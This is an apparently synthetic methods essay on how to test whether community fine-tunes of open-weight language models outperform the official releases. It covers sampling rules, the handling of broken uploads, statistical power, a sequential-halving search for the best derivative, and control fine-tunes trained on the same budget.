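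One prolific uploader can fill a list with near-identical models. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026), a study of fine-tunes tagged "decision-model", therefore took one model per group for each parent model, in order of downloads. The researchers fixed this rule before running the second and third parents, and ended up with 31 usable models from 26 groups. However, taking models in download order favours popular ones. To estimate an average, it is better to randomly draw uploaders, then one model from each, and weight each model by the number its uploader has on the list.

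The plan also has to specify how to count broken uploads, because this choice can affect the result more than everything else. Suppose the official release scores 70%, a quarter of derivatives will not run, and the rest score 5 points below the official release on average. The average change is then about −21 points if broken models are scored as zero, and −5 if they are left out. The main analysis should leave them out, since a user with a broken file tries another. It should also report the share of broken models next to the result.

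A model may also fail only because the software around it has changed. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the software packages submitted to the contest did not build, mostly because entrants had not specified which versions of other programs the packages needed. The organisers repaired many by hand. A large study could allow each failed model one attempt with software from its upload date and a fixed half hour of repair.

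To test the claim about specialists, two people read each model's page and record its declared purpose before anyone sees a score. The researchers then draw 40 derivatives per release for each of three skills, such as mathematics, coding and agent work, or take all of them if there are fewer than 40.

### Baselines, settings and questions

The study runs every test on both official versions of the model and uses their scores on the pilot questions to choose the main baseline. Choosing the higher scorer on the main test would tend to overstate the baseline's performance, because part of its lead could be luck. The study should also test the newest official release of about the same size, since a user could download that instead.

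Tuning the temperature separately for a thousand models would cost too much, so the researchers can use the settings on each model's page, or its parent's settings if the page gives none. They keep the questions, marking program, token limit and hardware the same for every model. Each model answers 1,000 public questions and 1,000 fresh ones, and the researchers compare its gain over its parent on the two sets.

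The 2023 contest shows why the fresh questions matter. Each team had 24 hours on one GPU to fine-tune a model from an approved list. The organisers published one set of tasks at the start and kept another secret until submissions closed. The correlation between models' results on the two sets was −0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other, and some entries did no better than guessing on some of the hidden tasks. Saroufim and colleagues point out that the two sets may also have tested different skills. Also, only the ten best teams in each track had their models tested on the hidden tasks, and correlations tend to be low in a small group chosen for high scores. A new study should therefore match the public and fresh questions by skill, and give the fresh ones to every model in the sample.

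Realistic tasks cost too much to run on every model. The researchers can run them on the finalists and on 30 derivatives from the random sample, which is enough to estimate roughly whether models with larger benchmark gains also improve more at real work.

### How many models and how many questions

Suppose the true gains of a release's derivatives have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each derivative's score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard error of the average gain over 200 derivatives is then

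√((10² + 1.4²)/200) = 0.71 points

It would still be 0.71 with 4,000 questions per model instead of 1,000, but it would fall to 0.50 with 400 models. Real differences between derivatives contribute most to this figure, so adding models reduces it far more than adding questions.

But this formula is valid only if the 200 gains have independent errors, and they don't, because the researchers subtract the same official score from each derivative's score. If the official version scores a point too high by chance, all 200 gains are a point too low, and so is their average, no matter how many derivatives the researchers add.

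Running the official version more often helps. *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* describes a similar problem in medicine, where several treatments share one control group. The statistician Dunnett showed that the control group should be about as many times larger than each treatment group as the square root of the number of treatments. For 200 derivatives, each run once, that suggests about 14 runs of the official version.

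But repeated runs do not remove every error that the runs share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test. If the 1,000 questions happen to suit the official version better than its derivatives, rerunning the same questions will not reveal it.

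The table combines these errors for one release. It assumes that, with 1,000 questions, a single run of the official version adds an error of 1 point and the choice of questions adds 0.6 points.

| Derivatives | Runs of the official version | Questions | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.0 point |
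| 400 | 14 | 1,000 | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 14 | 4,000 | 0.8 points |

If the official version is run only once, doubling the number of derivatives hardly helps. Running it thirteen more times helps much more and requires only 13,000 answers, compared with 200,000 for the extra derivatives.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they test a sample of people on a sample of words. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain that an experiment with too few words needs far more people, and that sometimes no number of people is enough. For a claim about open models in general, the number of releases is the limit. In the four trees that Kahana and colleagues tested, the gap between a random derivative and the official version had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so an average over five releases would have a standard error of about 1.4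 points even if the researchers measured each release perfectly.

Testing a single winner is a different calculation, in which only questions matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions needed to detect a true gain δ in a paired comparison:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

For a 5% significance test, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The σ² terms are the variances due to randomness in the models' answers, and the K terms are the numbers of runs.

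With one run per model, the three variances add up to roughly the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If that share is 15%, detecting a 2-point gain takes 2.8² × 0.15/0.02², or about 2,900 questions. The 15% is a reasonable guess because Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is 0.16.

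Fresh questions are expensive, but running each model more times can reduce the number needed. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. If prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance, five runs of each model would reduce the total variance from 0.15 to 0.07, and the study would need about 1,400 questions. Even with unlimited runs, it would need about 1,000.

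Testing five finalists instead of one makes it more likely that at least one will appear better by chance. Lowering the significance threshold to 1% for each finalist compensates for this, but raises the number of questions needed from 2,900 to about 4,400. The test's writers also have to avoid padding it with variants of the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation accounted for related questions.

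A study that uses realistic tasks can detect only large gains. If the original and modified models get different results on 30% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 230 tasks.

The whole plan requires the following answers, apart from the realistic tasks:

| Stage | Models per release | Answers per model | Total for five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
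| Most downloaded derivatives | 30 | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Specialists in three skills | 120 | 2,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Official versions, 14 runs of every test | 2 | 112,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Search for the best derivative | 1,000 | 50 on average | 250,000 |
| Five finalists and both official versions, unused questions | 7 | 4,400 | 154,000 |

The main obstacle is probably writing and checking about 8,400 new questions, rather than computation. The general test and the three skill tests need 1,000 questions each, and testing the finalists requires another 4,400.

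### Finding the best derivative cheaply

The random sample will probably miss the best derivative, so the study needs a separate search. Testing 1,000 candidates on 2,500 questions each would take 2.5 million answers per release. Sequential halving needs far fewer because it drops weak models early. In its standard form, it tests every candidate on a few questions, drops the worse half, and tests the rest on more questions, repeating until one model is left.

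Kahana and colleagues made two changes. They gave all surviving models the same questions, so that no model could get ahead by drawing easier ones. Because most uploads are far worse than the best, they also kept only 100 models after the first round, however many had entered. They used 60% of the answers in that round to reduce the risk of dropping a good model. With a budget of 50 answers per candidate, every model answers 30 questions in the first round. The number per model then rises to 75, 150, 300 and 600 as models are eliminated.

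Over 100 repetitions in each tree, the model the search found ranked between 1.6th and 3.6th on average, while standard sequential halving with the same budget found models ranked between 8th and 41st. In the Llama tree, the model the search chose averaged 73.6%, compared with 71.3% for the official version and 74.7% for the best derivative. The search only chooses finalists, which still need to be tested on unused questions.

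A search for general ability can also discard a model that is excellent at one skill in the first round. Finding the best model at a particular skill, such as a dangerous one, requires a separate search with questions about that skill.

A study cannot use the scores from such a search to estimate how good the average derivative is. Suppose two models would each solve 60% of all possible questions. One gets 50% on its first 30 questions, and the search drops it. The other gets 70% on its first 30, so the search keeps testing it, and it solves 60% of the next 570, which brings its score down to 60.5%. The average of the two final scores is about 55%, not 60%. It is too low because the search never retests the model that started with bad luck, while the other model's lucky start is averaged with 570 more questions.

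Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that under sequential halving, a candidate's recorded average is too low on average if it loses and too high if it wins. They assume that each candidate gets independent questions, but the same mechanism operates when candidates share questions. Pooling all the answers instead would create the opposite problem, because the best models answer the most questions.

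Using only the first round avoids this bias, since nobody has dropped out yet. But that round has only 30 questions, the same ones for every model. Under the assumptions in the table of standard errors, the choice of questions alone would add an error of about 3.5 points.

### The same budget in other hands

Even a confirmed gain may have little to do with the skill of the person who made the derivative, because any competent developer with the same data and computing power might have achieved it. To test this, the researchers need a control model made from the same parent with the same budget.

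Suppose the parent scores 60%, a standard training recipe raises it to 66%, and the derivative scores 68%. Six points of the derivative's eight-point gain then came from additional training alone, and two came from its maker's choices. Training one control on the derivative's own data shows whether its training method made a difference, and training another on a standard public dataset shows whether its data did.

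Ideally the original developer would make the control, because it knows the model best. Few companies are likely to agree, so a standard recipe is more practical. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), for example, tests public models fine-tuned for software repair alongside the researchers' own fine-tunes, most of which have the same parent models as the public ones. The researchers used LoRA with the same learning rate throughout and always kept the last checkpoint, so they could not choose one that happened to score well. But they did not try to optimise the recipe, and a derivative may beat a control made with an unoptimised recipe without being exceptional. The control should get as many trial runs as the derivative's maker had, if the maker discloses that number.

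PostTrainBench's limit of ten hours on one GPU is a suitable budget for a control run. Each control needs several runs, preferably by different people or agents, because scores can vary between runs and between developers. In Rank and colleagues' results, the best agent's function-calling scores had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across runs. In *TrainExplorer*'s results for one of PostTrainBench's four pretrained models, fine-tunes by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and those by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, against 44.8% for the official version. A PostTrainBench run costs up to $30 in GPU time, so running two kinds of control three times each for 20 derivatives would cost at most $3,600.

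Extra training can also make a model worse. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gave six AI agents 24 hours to improve models that handle audio or video. In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task, the average score was below the starting model's, and the largest average gain across all the tasks was 0.73 points. If the control loses points, a derivative can beat it without beating the parent, so the study should report how the derivative compares with each.

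Specialized models also need to be compared with fine-tunes of the same parents built for other purposes. *One Offset, Many Models* did this with twelve popular fine-tunes, for purposes such as code or medicine, using the same analysis. If medical fine-tunes improve at mathematics as much as mathematical ones do, the gain probably comes from something general, such as a better answer format.

### What would confirm or refute each claim

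The same rule can apply to all three claims. If the whole confidence interval for the gain on fresh questions is above zero, the gain is real. If the whole interval is below 2 points, the study has ruled out a worthwhile gain. If both are true, the gain is real but too small to matter. If neither is true, the result is undecided and the study needs more data.

| Claim | Gain over the better official version | Interval |
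|---|---|---|
| The typical derivative scores higher | Average over the random sample, for uploads and for downloads | 95% |
| The best derivative scores higher | Each of the five finalists, on unused questions | 99% for each finalist |
| Specialists score higher at their skill | Average over derivatives with that declared purpose, separately for each skill | 95% |

The best-derivative claim is harder to refute than to confirm. One finalist with a clear lead is enough to confirm it. Refuting it requires all five finalists to fall short, and even then the search may have dropped a better model. The study should therefore report how many candidates it considered.

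A gain on the public, fresh and realistic tests together is strong evidence that a model has become more capable, though none of these rules shows this by itself. If the gain appears only on the public test, the likely causes are leaked questions, familiarity with the format or a lucky choice of model. If it appears on the public and fresh tests but not in realistic work, the derivative has improved at a narrow skill that the work hardly uses. If a derivative beats its parent but not the better official version, its maker has recovered ability that users could already get by downloading that version.

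The researchers should also test the study on models whose results they can predict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes cases with a known effect. The researchers could enter the official release a second time under another name, and add a fine-tune trained on the public questions. The duplicate should show no gain, and the fine-tune should gain more on the public questions than on the fresh ones. If either check fails, something is wrong with the set-up.

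At the end, the researchers publish every score, including those of broken, losing and abandoned models, with the result for each question. Others can then redo the analysis with free software. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that turns such results into confidence intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons. In one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after this correction. The researchers should keep the fresh questions private until they no longer need them.

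### Derivatives that the study would miss

A sample from Hugging Face leaves out models that people have deleted, share only on other sites, or keep private. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts or patient records has good reason to keep it private. Such models may be better than public ones, because their makers have data that nobody else has and a specific job to improve. They may also be worse, because nobody outside can check them, and the sample provides no evidence either way.

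Some companies might agree to run the fresh test on their private models and report the scores without sharing the weights. Companies with good results would probably be the ones to volunteer, so the average reported score would be too high. It would be better if companies committed, before running the test, to publishing their scores.

The study also measures what people have chosen to make, which may be far less than a determined expert could achieve. Few hobbyists try to improve a model's ability to attack computer networks, and those who succeed may not publish their models. A safety evaluator who finds no such gain among public derivatives still has to fine-tune the official release for that skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see how much it improves.
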